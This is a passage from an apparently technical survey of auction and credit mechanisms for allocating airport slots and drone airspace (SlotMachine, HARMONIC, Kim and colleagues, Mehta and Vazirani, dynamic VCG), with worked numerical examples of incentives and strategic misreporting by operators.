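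In the simplest example, the slots are one minute apart. Flight A has slot 1 and can accept six minutes' delay. Flight Z has slot 7, and its airline bids 60 credits for slot 1. The flights swap slots, and Z's airline pays only 6 credits, one for each minute saved, because nobody else wants slot 1. If A can accept only four minutes' delay, a third flight can make the trade possible. A moves to slot 3, flight B moves from slot 3 to slot 7, and Z takes slot 1. Z's airline again pays 6 credits, 2 to A's airline and 4 to B's.

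When two flights compete for a slot, the software chooses the allocation with the highest total bids and compensates the flight that misses out.

| Flight | Present slot | Bid for slot 1 | Bid for slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 6 | 50 | 40 |
| Z | 7 | 60 | 55 |

Y gets slot 1 and Z gets slot 2, because 50 + 55 is more than 60 + 40. After each airline pays 5 credits for the minutes saved, Y's airline gains 45 and Z's gains 50, a total of 95. If both could have had slot 1, the gains would have been 45 and 54, a total of 99. The rule multiplies these ideal gains by 95/99, giving 43.18 and 51.82, so Y's airline pays Z's airline 1.82 credits.

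To encourage airlines to offer slots, bidders also give them a bonus of 10 percent of the bidders' net gains. In the first example, the bonus is 10 percent of 54, so A's airline receives 11.4 credits altogether.

### Lies that pay in SlotMachine

Schuetz and colleagues say that the mechanism is strategyproof, but they give only an informal argument. Part of that argument assumes that the other airlines report honestly, so it could show at most that the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible.

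Their examples show that an airline can gain by bidding dishonestly. In the first, if Z's airline had bid 6 credits instead of 60, it would still have won slot 1 for 6 credits. Its apparent gain would have been zero, so it would have paid no bonus and saved 5.4 credits. In the contest with Y, Z's airline does better by exaggerating. If it bids 64 for slot 1 instead of 60, both flights get the same slots, but its ideal gain appears to be 58, so Y's airline has to pay it 3.50 credits instead of 1.82. Even after a slightly larger bonus payment, Z's airline is 1.51 credits better off than with an honest bid.

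The fixed rate of one credit per minute stops sellers from haggling over the price. But suppose A's airline wants 20 credits for its six minutes, and Z's airline would gladly give that many. At the fixed rate A's airline would get only six, so it keeps its slot and both airlines miss a worthwhile exchange. So the mechanism is not always Pareto efficient, although Schuetz and colleagues say it is. They argue that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, doesn't seem to apply. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is the more relevant obstacle, and a fixed price avoids it only by giving up some trades.

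### Optimising preferences without reading them

SlotMachine's encryption deals with a different problem, which is that airlines don't want anyone to see their preferences. It uses multi-party computation, in which several computers (nodes) calculate a result together without any of them seeing the full inputs. Airlines can host some of the nodes themselves, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

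In a simplified example with three nodes, an airline that values a slot at 40 splits this number into 900, 300 and −1,160 and sends one part to each node. Another airline splits its value of 25 into −500, 700 and −175. Each node adds the parts it receives, which gives 400, 1,000 and −1,335. These sums add up to 65, the total value of the list, although each node receives only numbers that look random.

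Finding the best list with an exact method might take too long under encryption, so the software uses a genetic algorithm. It generates many random lists, has the nodes score them, and combines and alters the best ones to make new lists. The scores could reveal airlines' preferences, because anyone who sees how a score changes when two flights swap places learns something about what the slots are worth to the airlines. To limit this, the nodes can reveal, for example, only the ranking of the lists or only which lists are in the top tenth. The final flight order still has to be public.

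In *A Privacy-Preserving Target Time Management System for Air Traffic Flow Management*, Gruber, Harzfeld and colleagues tested this kind of search on data from 51 restrictions at Zurich Airport. Scoring 100,000 lists typically took 7 to 10 minutes when the nodes revealed the full ranking. It took 17 to 20 minutes when they revealed only which of ten score bands each list fell into. These times exclude network delays. Schuetz and colleagues wanted an answer within 15 minutes, so what the nodes reveal matters, although the search can stop early and use the best list found so far.

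Gruber and colleagues conclude that the lists are almost as good as those from an exact method, but their scale understates the difference. It runs from the worst possible list to the best, and the worst lists carry penalties of about 200 billion points for impossible assignments. In the largest case, with 122 flights, one list came within 0.0005 percent of the top of the scale, yet its score for the airlines was 6.1 million points, 13 percent below the maximum of 7.0 million. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because the list also had to suit the airport.

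None of this work tests the credits. Schuetz and colleagues left experiments with the auction to future work. CORDIS's *AI powered flight allocation cuts costs and delays* reports later simulations, but these concern finding good flight orders while hiding airlines' information.

### Replacing credits with equity weights

SlotMachine's successor, HARMONIC, dropped the auction. In *Towards a Mechanism for Ensuring Equity Over Time Among Airspace Users*, Harzfeld, Gruber and colleagues instead adjust how much each airline's preferences count, based on its average delay over the previous 20 restrictions. If an airline's average is 15 minutes and the overall average is 10, its contribution to the inequality measure is 1.5 × ln 1.5, or about 0.61. The software can then give that airline's preferences more weight. Harzfeld and colleagues tried 120 versions on the Zurich data, and some reduced inequality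 over time with little effect on the quality of the lists.

An airline earns credits by agreeing to a delay, whereas equity weights compensate it for having been delayed, even if the delay did it no harm. Delay here means the difference between a flight's assigned time and its preferred time. If airlines supply the preferred times themselves, they can exaggerate their delays by requesting times they don't need. HARMONIC also limits what airlines may submit, for example by capping the values in their preferences, but a cap doesn't identify which flights are truly urgent.

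Gruber and colleagues report that the number of Swiss passengers who missed connections fell by a third in live trials at Zurich in May and June 2025. The airport ran the system and could see the airlines' preferences. The trials are encouraging evidence for exchanging slots between airlines, but not for credits or encryption.

### Sharing out a shortage in fractions

Kim and colleagues analyse credits more rigorously. When bad weather cuts an airport's capacity, their mechanism first reduces every airline's endowment of slots by the same proportion. If the airport can take 39 arrivals in an hour instead of 52, an airline with five slots is entitled to 3.75. It can only land whole flights, so credits settle the difference. At a price of 20 credits per slot, the airline pays 5 credits if it lands four flights and receives 15 if it lands three.

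The airline has to weigh each landing against what the credits could do later. With *w* credits, an entitlement of *e* slots and a price of *p*, it chooses the number of landings *K* that maximises

value of *K* landings now + *J*(*w* − (*K* − *e*)*p*),

where *J* is its forecast of what its remaining credits will be worth. It can't spend more credits than it has.

Suppose a slot's price is 30 credits, and avoiding further delay is worth $900 for the airline's most urgent flight, $500 for the next, then $200 and $100. If the airline expects each credit to save $10 later, a slot has to be worth at least $300, so it lands two flights. If it expects only $4 per credit, the threshold falls to $120 and it lands three.

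The auction raises prices until demand fits capacity, so demand must not rise with the price. But demand can rise if extra credits quickly become useless. Suppose an airline has no credits and two slots worth 4 each to it. It can use only ten credits, each worth 1. At a price of 5, it sells both slots. At a price of 10, selling one slot brings in all the credits it can use, so it keeps the other. Kim and colleagues prove that demand never rises with the price if each further slot is worth no more than the last and the value of an extra credit falls as the balance grows, but no faster than in inverse proportion to it, so that doubling the balance, for example, at most halves that value.

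### Why printing credits doesn't help

With credits, the authority could create from nothing the subsidy that an efficient exchange needs, which seems to get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

But creating new credits reduces the purchasing power of existing ones. Suppose three airlines have 100 credits each, and the authority creates 60 more to help two of them trade. The third still has 100, but its share of all credits falls from 33 percent to 28 percent. Kim and colleagues therefore require that an airline that neither pays nor receives credits not lose any of its share, a condition they call weak nontrader neutrality. They show that, if at least one such airline has credits, this is the same as requiring the authority to pay out no more credits than it collects.

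If each airline expects every credit to be worth a fixed amount later, credits work like money for the trade at hand. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem then applies, so no mechanism can be efficient, truthful, voluntary and neutral towards nontraders all at once.

### An auction in subgroups

Kim and colleagues keep participation voluntary and protect nontraders, but accept some loss of efficiency and truthfulness. They hold an auction for each block of time.

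1. The software divides the airlines into subgroups with similar total entitlements and gives each subgroup its share of the slots.
2. In each subgroup, the price rises from zero. Airlines state how many slots they want at each price, and the price stops when demand matches the subgroup's slots. If demand drops below that number, the price goes back one step.
3. The lowest of the subgroup prices becomes the price for everyone.
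4. In subgroups where demand is now too high, each airline first gets the slots it wants, up to its entitlement rounded down. The software gives out the rest in random order.
5. Airlines pay or receive credits for the difference between their landings and their entitlements. The software then rescales all balances to keep the total constant.

Flights without a slot can try again in the next block.

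The common price limits what an airline can gain by hiding its demand. Suppose airlines X and W form a subgroup with four slots, and each is entitled to two. X values four landings at 50, 50, 50 and 45 credits, while W values two at 40 and 10. If this is the only subgroup, honest bidding raises the price to 41. X gets all four slots, pays 82 for the two extra ones and has a utility of 113. If X pretends to want only three slots, the price stops at 11. X then pays 11 for one extra slot and has a utility of 139, so it gains 26 by lying.

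If a second subgroup has a price of 20 and X is honest, everyone trades at 20, X gets three slots, and its utility is 130. The lie still lowers the price to 11, but X gains only 9. If the second subgroup's price is 11 or less, the lie has no effect. However, this protection can make the allocation inefficient. When the second subgroup's price is 20, W keeps a slot that is worth 40 to W and 45 to X. Kim and colleagues prove efficiency only for a single subgroup in which every airline gets the number of slots it asked for.

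They also prove a general limit on the average gain from lying. If a lie doesn't change the common price, it can't help, because the airline gets the smaller of the number it asks for and a cap that its report can't affect. If the lie does change the price, the gain is at most *M*, the highest possible value of an airline's landings plus the difference in value between holding all the credits and none. The average gain is therefore at most *M* × *q*, where *q* is the largest probability that one airline's lie changes the price. If *M* is $100,000 and *q* is 5 percent, the limit is $5,000.

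More subgroups provide more competing prices, which can reduce *q*, but they also make each subgroup smaller, so each airline has more influence on its subgroup's price. X could bring its price down from 41 to 11 because it had only one rival. Since the lowest price applies to everyone, one small subgroup with an unusually low price can change the result for the whole airport. Kim and colleagues therefore don't claim that *q* always falls as the number of subgroups rises.

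The promise that nobody loses by taking part is also weaker than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues compare each airline's result with its entitlement rounded down. An airline with one flight in the hour is entitled to 0.75 of a slot, which rounds down to zero, so any result meets the standard.

### A day at San Francisco

Kim and colleagues tested the auction on the 591 arrivals scheduled at San Francisco for 20 August 2026, under the mild and severe capacity cuts described earlier. They compared it with ration-by-schedule followed by Compression. In the model, an airline cancels any flight delayed more than three hours and refunds $305 per passenger.

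They tried four ways of sharing out the starting credits: equally, or in proportion to each airline's estimated delay costs, seats or flights.

| | Current rules | Equal | Delay costs | Seats | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case: total cost | $72,200 | $42,500 | $25,900 | $29,800 | $27,100 |
| Mild case: flights over 15 minutes late | 78 | 33 | 28 | 23 | 43 |
| Severe case: total cost | $6.08m | $5.00m | $5.40m | $5.35m | $5.65m |
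| Severe case: cancelled flights | 30 | 51 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| Severe case: passengers on cancelled flights | 4,000 | 6,600 | 3,300 | 2,700 | 4,100 |

Credits cut costs by 41 to 64 percent in the mild case, where no flights were cancelled, and by 7 to 18 percent in the severe case. Equal shares did worst in the mild case, probably because airlines with many flights ran short of credits. In the severe case, equal shares had the lowest total cost but by far the most cancellations.

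That last result depends on counting only refunds as the cost of a cancellation. Equal shares cost about $354,000 less than shares by seats but led to 20 more cancelled flights. If rebooking passengers and moving crews and aircraft cost more than about $17,700 per cancelled flight, shares by seats would be cheaper. With around 130 passengers on each cancelled flight, that is less than $140 per passenger, so equal shares probably aren't the best choice in practice.

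Dividing credits among airlines in proportion to their delay costs worked best in the mild case. Kim and colleagues estimated those costs from public data, but an authority that asked airlines for them would give them a reason to exaggerate. Dividing credits by number of seats worked nearly as well in the mild case and slightly better in the severe one. Seats are also easy to verify, so they look like the better basis.

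All these savings assume that airlines bid their true costs. The simulation also covers only one day, so it doesn't show whether airlines would value credits as predicted over months of good and bad weather.

### Karma and repeated access

"Karma" schemes use credits where operators compete repeatedly for the same resource. Kim and colleagues compare their work with two of them. Elokda and colleagues study users whose urgency varies from one occasion to the next and who own nothing at the start. Vuppalapati and colleagues give each user a fair share, but consider only how much each user wants, not how much it values each unit. Neither scheme deals with airlines that differ in how they value each slot and already hold slots for particular times.

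A simple version shows why repetition helps. Suppose two drone operators meet at the same crossing every day. Going first is worth 10 to an operator whose flight is urgent and 1 to an operator whose flight is not. Going second is worth nothing. Each flight has a one-in-five chance of being urgent, independently of the other. Each operator can bid one credit or none. The higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other, and a coin toss decides ties.

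If the two operators met only once, both would bid their credit whether or not their flights were urgent, and average welfare would be 2.80. Always letting the more urgent flight go first would give 4.24. If the operators keep meeting and bid only when their flights are urgent, welfare averages 3.78 when they start with one credit each and 4.18 when they start with ten. The remaining loss comes from days when an operator has an urgent flight but no credits left.

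Bidding this way is also in the operators' interest if they expect to keep meeting and care as much about later days as about today. If each starts with ten credits, an extra credit is worth between about 1.6 and 4.8 to an operator, depending on its balance. Bidding a credit improves its result today by 5 on average if its flight is urgent, but only by 0.5 if it isn't. So it bids when its flight is urgent and saves its credits otherwise.

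Credits behave most like money when operators return often and each purchase uses a small share of their balance. The value of a credit then hardly changes from one purchase to the next. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed how to convert monetary mechanisms into credit mechanisms that are approximately truthful when an authority allocates a resource repeatedly. Kim and colleagues note that these guarantees don't directly apply to airlines that already own slots.

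Repetition alone can't show that one operator's flights are always more important than another's. If one of the drone operators carried blood and every flight was urgent, it would soon run out of credits, because it would rarely let the other go first. The authority would have to give it more credits or give it priority outside the scheme.

Credits suit airlines at a busy airport. The Zurich data contain 51 restrictions from an eight-week trial, almost one a day, so an airline that gives way on Monday may need its credits by Wednesday. A photographer who flies over the city once a year has no such reason to save, and would spend their whole starting allowance on that one flight, however urgent it was.

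## Coordinating operators through prices for time and place

An authority can set one public price for each time window, in money or credits, and let operators choose. The prices are market-clearing if, when every operator picks the option that leaves it best off, no window exceeds its capacity and every window with spare capacity has a price of zero.

In the corridor, prices of 3, 1 and 0 clear the market. The table shows what each operator would gain from each window after paying for it.

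| Operator | Window 1, price 3 | Window 2, price 1 | Window 3, price 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 97 | 19 | 0 |
| Delivery firm | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Surveyor | 27 | 28 | 28 |

The photographer wants the first window. The delivery firm likes the first and second equally, and the surveyor likes the second and third equally, so the authority can satisfy everyone by giving the firm the second window and the surveyor the third. Each operator then pays exactly what it would under VCG. The VCG calculation priced the first window at 3 for the photographer and 82 for the surveyor, but here everyone sees the same list of prices, which is easier to defend in public.

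Other prices also clear the corridor. If the last window still costs nothing, the second can cost up to 2 and the first up to 82. At the highest prices, the photographer would pay 82, but it could save money by reporting a delay cost of 10 instead of 80. The highest clearing price for the first window would then be 12, and the photographer would still win that window. At the lowest prices, no operator can gain by misreporting its delay cost.

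### Why the lowest prices equal VCG payments

When each participant wants one item, the lowest clearing prices always equal the VCG payments, as the photographer's price of 3 illustrates. Leonard (1983) showed this in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions*, and Mehta and Vazirani (2013) give a complete proof in *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*.

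At the lowest prices, a chain of indifferent operators connects every window to one priced at zero. If some windows had no such connection, the authority could lower their prices slightly without changing anyone's choice. The surveyor is indifferent between the last two windows, so the second costs exactly 1 more than the third, which is the value the surveyor would gain by moving up. The delivery firm is indifferent between the first two, so the first costs exactly 2 more than the second. The first window's price of 3 is therefore the total value the other two would gain by moving up if the photographer left. Since they could make those moves, the photographer's VCG payment is at least 3.

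It also can't be more than 3. Suppose the photographer leaves and the others rearrange themselves however they like. At clearing prices nobody wanted to move, so no operator can gain more from moving than the price difference between its new window and its old one. When we add up these differences, the prices in the middle of the chain cancel, leaving the price of the photographer's window minus the price of the window that ends up empty, which is at most 3.

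### Mehta and Vazirani's market for delay

Mehta and Vazirani apply this result to landings at one airport. Airlines pay the FAA to avoid delay on individual flights. For each flight, the airline lists the landing slots it can use and the cost of the delay in each. These costs can follow any pattern, including sudden jumps.

The software chooses the assignment that minimises

sum of *c*(*f*, *s*) × *x*(*f*, *s*) over all flights *f* and slots *s*,

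where *c* is the reported delay cost and *x* is 1 if the flight gets the slot and 0 if it doesn't. Every flight must get a slot, and no slot may exceed its capacity. This is a linear programme and, as in the vertiport auction, total unimodularity guarantees a best solution that uses only whole flights.

The prices come from a second linear programme, called the dual. It sets a price *p*(*s*) for each slot and a full cost *t*(*f*) for each flight, so as to maximise

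sum of *t*(*f*) over all flights − sum of capacity × *p*(*s*) over all slots,

where *t*(*f*) may not exceed *p*(*s*) + *c*(*f*, *s*) for any slot the flight can use. At the solution, each flight has the slot with the lowest total of price and delay cost, and any slot with room left is free. The prices therefore clear the market.

In the corridor, the best order costs the delivery firm 2 in delay and the surveyor 2, a total of 4. With prices included, the full costs are 3 for the photographer, 3 for the delivery firm and 2 for the surveyor, a total of 8. Subtracting the 4 that the authority collects leaves 4 again, because the two programmes always reach the same total.

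To compute the result quickly, Mehta and Vazirani turn the assignment into a matching problem. Each flight is linked to every slot it can use, with a delay cost on each link. A dummy participant takes all the leftover places at the same cost everywhere. Standard methods then find the complete matching with the lowest total cost in a number of steps that depends on the number of flights and slots, but not on the size of the costs. The distributed European mechanism, by contrast, can reach its limit on rounds before its prices settle.

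The matching may produce clearing prices that are too high, so a further procedure lowers them. Suppose the prices of the corridor's three windows start at 82, 2 and 0. The photographer is indifferent between the first two windows, so their prices have to fall together. At 81 and 1, the surveyor becomes indifferent between the second and third windows, so the second price cannot fall further. The first price keeps falling to 3, where the delivery firm becomes indifferent between the first two windows.

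Mehta and Vazirani propose handling a whole day of flights at several airports by repeating the market at each airport every couple of hours, when the flights involved are already in the air. Airlines would know their costs well by then, but a delayed flight would have to wait in the air, which burns more fuel than waiting at the gate.

Their market also avoids the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem only because airlines start with no slots. An airline that would get an early slot for free under ration-by-schedule would have to buy it. Mehta and Vazirani suggest using the revenue to reduce landing fees for low-budget airlines. Like any refund, an airline's discount must not depend on its own bids.

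### When one operator wants several windows

Like the Indian slot mechanism, Mehta and Vazirani's market treats every flight as a separate participant, which gives airlines with several flights a reason to misreport. Suppose an authority sells two identical windows at the same price. Operator A values a first window at 10 and a second at 6, and operator B values one at 5.

| | Price per window | A's gain | Welfare |
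|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for two windows | 5 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 16 |
| A asks for one window | 0 | 10 | 15 |

If A asks for two windows, the price has to reach 5 to keep B out, and A pays 5 for each. If A asks for only one, the price is zero and B gets the other window, although A values it more than B does. Economists call asking for less to keep the price down "demand reduction". An airline did this in the subgroup auction for credits when it hid its demand for a fourth slot.

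*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that auctions with a single price generally allocate items inefficiently, because a bid for one more item can raise the price of the items a bidder would have won anyway.

A VCG payment for A's whole fleet, as in the vertiport auction, solves the problem. A's presence reduces B's gain by 5, so A pays 5 for both windows and gains 11. Charging each flight separately would total 10, because B could use the window freed by removing either flight. This overstates the harm, since B can use only one window. However, under the fleet payment, operators no longer face a common price. A pays an average of 2.50 per window, while B would have to pay 6 for one.

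Operators can also all ask for less than they want at the same time. Engelmann and Grimm (2009), in *Bidding behavior in multi unit auctions*, run experiments with two bidders who each place the same value on two units. They note that single-price auctions generally have several equilibria in which bidders reduce their demand for every unit after the first. For example, if two operators each value each of two windows at 10 and both ask for two, the price rises to 10 and neither gains anything. But if each asks for only one, the price is zero and each operator gains 10.

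According to *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014), having more bidders or more units can significantly lessen demand reduction. A vertiport shared by two fleets is therefore probably more prone to it than an airport used by 50 airlines, unless one airline operates most of the airport's flights.

In Mehta and Vazirani's market, an airline gives each of its flights a separate list of costs. But an airline may be able to cope with a delay to either of two connecting flights and not to both. Separate lists can't express this, so even an honest airline has to guess which costs to enter.

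### Prices for whole routes

A drone crossing a city needs room in several regions in turn, whereas a landing needs only one slot. In *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility*, Maheshwari and colleagues divide the airspace into regions and limit how many vehicles can enter, leave or stay in each one at any moment. Entering, leaving and staying can each have their own price for each region and moment, and a route costs the sum of the prices along it.

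A service provider gives each vehicle a budget of credits for each auction. The vehicle chooses the best route on its menu that it can afford, or stays on the ground, and can save unspent credits for later auctions. Even an urgent flight can't buy a route priced at 160 credits if it has only 150. Maheshwari and colleagues leave open how best to set the budgets.

As with the European bundles of time windows, sometimes no prices clear the market. Suppose three small regions each have room for one drone, and three drones want to fly at the same time. The first needs regions 1 and 2, the second needs 2 and 3, and the third needs 1 and 3. Each route is worth 10 credits to its operator. Any two routes share a region, so only one drone can fly. If the first drone flies, region 3 is empty, so its price must be zero. Region 2 then has to cost at least 10 to keep the second drone out, and region 1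 at least 10 to keep the third out. The first drone's operator would have to pay at least 20 for a route worth 10, so that drone wouldn't fly either.

If drones could take fractions of routes, a price of 5 per region would clear the market, and each drone would get half its route. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that clearing prices always exist when fractions are allowed. Their method first finds these prices, then turns the fractions into whole routes.

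### Searching for prices without seeing valuations

The search runs in two loops:

1. The provider sends each vehicle the current prices and the share of each part of the airspace it expects the vehicle to use.
2. The vehicle's software privately works out which shares would suit it best and sends back only that request.
3. The provider raises prices where requests exceed capacity and lowers them where there is room. It repeats the first three steps a set number of times, 30 in the main experiments.
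4. The provider then adjusts the weight on each vehicle's budget and starts the inner loop again from the latest prices.

The inner loop maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the vehicles' utilities, minus a term for saved credits. In simpler markets, using the budgets as weights is enough to find clearing prices. Here, the weights need correcting because each vehicle may take only one route in total, which affects how it can spend its budget. The correction depends on the vehicles' private values, and the provider estimates it from their requests. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if the corrections converge, the prices clear the market when vehicles can be allocated fractions of routes. In practice, the software stops when the remaining errors are small.

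To assign whole routes, the provider ranks the vehicles by the share of its favourite route that each received. Each vehicle in turn takes the best available route it can afford at the prices found, and the provider closes each region once it is full. The three drones tie with half a route each. Whichever comes first flies and pays 10, and the other two stay on the ground. The unused region still has a price of 5, so the final prices no longer quite clear the market.

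Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method on 177 simulated drone deliveries over Toulouse during a 100-minute period, using flight paths generated by Airbus. Each drone could take its preferred route or one of four delayed alternatives. A drone that got no route could try again in the next auction, but left the system after two postponements. The researchers cut capacity to 60 or 50 percent of what the drones' preferred routes required. They compared the method with two auctions in which prices only rise.

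| | 60% capacity: postponed | 60%: never flew | 50% capacity: postponed | 50%: never flew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-loop search | 12 | 0 | 96 | 35 |
| Rising prices, with budgets | 17 | 0 | 84 | 43 |
| Rising prices, without budgets | 32 | 24 | 87 | 70 |

The two-loop search got the most drones into the air at 50 percent capacity, but it also postponed more of them. After the provider had assigned whole routes, no more than 0.6 percent of all parts of the network had a price above zero despite having spare capacity. However, the table shows only the number of flights, not their value. The researchers also drew values and budgets at random, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the most valuable deliveries took place.

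### Private answers can still be false

Even if operators never state their valuations, they can respond to prices as if those valuations were different. Suppose the first of the three drones responds to every price as if its route were worth 6 instead of 10. All three drones have enough credits, and each saved credit is worth 1 to its operator. The shares stay at one half, but the prices of the three regions become 3, 3 and 7. The first drone's route now costs 6, while the other two still cost 10. The first drone keeps its place in the ranking, so it still flies one time in three if the provider breaks ties at random. When it flies, it now gains 4 credits instead of nothing.

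Maheshwari and colleagues assume that vehicles follow the algorithm, and they leave methods for checking honesty to future work. They suggest having software on the operator's own computer respond on the vehicle's behalf, but the operator could give that software a false value. SlotMachine's encryption hides bids, but it also doesn't make honest bidding the best choice. In Mehta and Vazirani's market, an airline with one flight has no reason to lie, but it has to reveal its delay costs to the FAA.

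When each operator wants one window, an authority can get truthful answers while asking them to disclose less by raising prices from zero. In the corridor, all three operators first ask for the first window. When its price reaches 1, the surveyor is just as happy with the second. At a price of 2, so is the delivery firm, but the three operators want only the first two windows. The authority then raises both prices by 1, to 3 and 1, and the surveyor becomes willing to take the third.

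These are the VCG payments for the values behind the answers, so an operator does best to answer honestly as long as the others answer consistently with some fixed values. The answers still reveal some information about those values. The authority learns that the surveyor values the second window at 1 more than the third. It learns only that the photographer values the first window at least 2 more than the second, and not that the true difference is 80.

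### Negotiating over complete plans

Operators can also bargain over complete plans instead of buying separate windows. The auction in *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of safe plans, such as possible landing orders. Operators take turns naming the plan they currently prefer. By naming a plan, an operator promises every other operator a fixed number of credits if that plan goes ahead. Operators don't have to reveal their costs or how much they value a credit.

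In the paper's example, two operators choose between two plans, and each promise is for one credit.

| | Cost of plan 1 | Cost of plan 2 | Value of a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 10 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Operator B | 7 | 9 | 1.2 |

A names plan 2 and B names plan 1. A then names plan 2 again, which raises its promise to two credits. Plan 2 now costs B 9 − 2.4 = 6.6, while plan 1 would cost it 8.2 because of its own promise to A. B therefore also names plan 2, which returns one credit to A. They agree on plan 2, A pays one credit, and the total cost before payments is 13 instead of 17.

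If the operators keep returning to the same position without agreeing, the number of credits per promise shrinks. Im and colleagues prove that the process always ends. They tested it on four aircraft approaching the same point, which can arrive in 24 different orders. In at least three quarters of 1,000 trials, the chosen order had the lowest possible total cost, and in the worst trial the cost was 20.3 percent above that minimum. The typical negotiation took 53 steps, or 53 seconds at one message per second, and the longest took more than six minutes. Stopping after five steps raised the typical excess cost from zero to 182.7 percent. The list of plans grows quickly with the number of aircraft, since ten aircraft can land in more than 3.6 million orders.

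B can do better by looking ahead and naming plan 1 once more before giving in. A then raises its promise on plan 2 to three credits, and B accepts and returns one, so A pays two. B's final cost falls from 7.8 to 6.6. Im and colleagues exclude this kind of strategy from their model by assuming that each operator considers only its best choice at the current step. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (Im 2026) nevertheless lists incentive compatibility among the method's established properties. The example shows that this claim is too strong if operators can plan ahead.

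*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) adds a regulator to the negotiation. If an agreement would cost a participant more credits than it has, the regulator asks for new plans that give more weight to that participant's costs. In simulations, the Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta control centres negotiated over routes for 30 flights. When credits had the lowest value, 90 percent of cases ended with a lower total cost than the first agreement. The method assumes that participants follow the rules, and Im and colleagues warn that repeated rounds may reveal how much each participant values credits.

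### Checking facts that operators report

An authority can't observe what a delay costs an operator, but it can check an aircraft's reported arrival time against independent surveillance. In *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), the coordinator does this and rejects reports that differ too much from the surveillance estimate. It then schedules landings using the remaining reports, allowing for errors in the estimate and weighting each report by how much it trusts the aircraft.

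In simulations with five aircraft, two of which could lie, the precautions reduced average costs by 19 to 26 percent when the liars wanted to cause disruption, but by only 3 to 5 percent when they lied for their own benefit. When everyone was honest, the precautions raised costs by 5 to 11 percent because the coordinator relied less on accurate reports. With self-interested liars, the precautions would therefore probably reduce costs overall only if lying were at least as common as honesty. Im and colleagues suggest penalties for reports that conflict with surveillance data, but leave their design to future work.

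## Checking for manipulation over time, by groups and through false identities

The proofs for VCG payments cover one operator making one report at one time. But operators return every few minutes, can coordinate their bids, can register under several names and may want to hurt a competitor.

### Waiting for a cheaper window

Suppose a landing pad can take one drone per window, and the authority holds a separate auction for each window. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The numbers below come from an ice cream example in Parkes (2007), *Online Mechanisms*.

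| Operator | Windows it can use | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 2 | 100 |
| B | 1 or 2 | 80 |
| C | 2 | 60 |

If everyone bids honestly as soon as possible, A wins the first window for 80 and B wins the second for 60. If A waits until the second window to bid, B gets the first for nothing, and A beats C in the second and pays 60. Each auction is strategyproof on its own, but A saves 20 by choosing which rivals to face. The vertiport auction of Su and colleagues also runs in rounds, so an operator that can wait may be able to gain in the same way.

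The authority can look for aircraft that were ready to fly well before their operators bid. This is weak evidence of deliberate delay, because the customer may have ordered late. Parkes's remedy is to charge each winner the lowest bid that would have won it any of the windows it said it could use. A then pays 60 even if it bids at once, because a bid just above 60 would have won the second window. The authority can't set A's price until it has received the bids for that window.

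This rule always serves the highest bidder present, which can waste windows. Suppose one flight is worth 100 in either window and another is worth 99 in the first window only. The flexible flight gets the first window, the other flight doesn't fly, and the second window stays empty, so welfare is 100 instead of 199. Parkes proves that welfare never falls below half of what an authority with perfect foresight could achieve. No truthful, voluntary auction can guarantee more unless it uses chance, though a method that ignores incentives can guarantee about 62 percent.

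The rule also relies on operators reporting their deadlines honestly. If A can use only the first window and says so, it pays 80. If it claims that it could also wait for the second, it still wins the first but pays only 60. A computing centre can deter this lie by holding back a job's results until the customer's stated deadline, but an authority can't hold back a landing, so it would have to check deadlines against battery charge or customer bookings. Parkes proves that no such auction can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible welfare if operators can overstate how long they can wait.

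### Forecasting demand with dynamic VCG

An authority with a good forecast can achieve higher expected welfare than it would by always serving the highest bidder present. Parkes and Singh (2003), in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, studied VCG payments for operators that come and go, and Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, developed a version with payments in every period. Both approaches require the authority to know how likely each kind of future request is. In each window, the authority chooses the allocation with the highest expected welfare from then on. It charges each operator for the expected loss its presence causes the others, now and later.

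Suppose the pad is again free for two windows. An inspection flight is worth 50 in either window, and a courier's flight is worth 20 in the first only. There is a 20 percent chance that an air taxi will request the second window, which would be worth 100 to it. If the inspection flight lands first, expected welfare is 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 70. If the courier lands first, it is 20 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 80.

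The authority therefore lets the courier land first and charges it 10, because waiting gives the inspection flight a one-in-five chance of losing 50. The inspection operator pays nothing and expects to gain 40. If it falsely claimed that it couldn't wait, it would land first but gain only 30 after paying the 20 that the courier would lose.

If the inspection operator knows about a conference that makes the air taxi 70 percent likely to come, waiting is worth only 15 to the operator, so it does better by lying. Truthful reporting is best only if the authority's forecast is right and the other operators are also truthful. The lie raises expected welfare from 105 to 120 if the operator is right about the conference, but lowers it from 80 to 70 if the operator is wrong.

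Bergemann and Välimäki prove that if the forecast is correct and the other operators are truthful, no operator gains by lying in any period, even if it knows everything the others know at that moment. No operator wants to drop out, and the authority never needs outside money. The proof assumes that each operator's private information is independent of the others', which is doubtful in airspace because one storm can raise everyone's delay costs.

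The charges can be much lower than in a one-off auction. Suppose three flights worth 100, 60 and 40 are waiting for a pad, no others will come, and each loses a tenth of its remaining value per window of delay. The flight worth 100 goes first and delays each of the others by one window. This reduces their values by 6 and 3.60, so it pays 9.60. A one-off auction for the first window would charge it 60.

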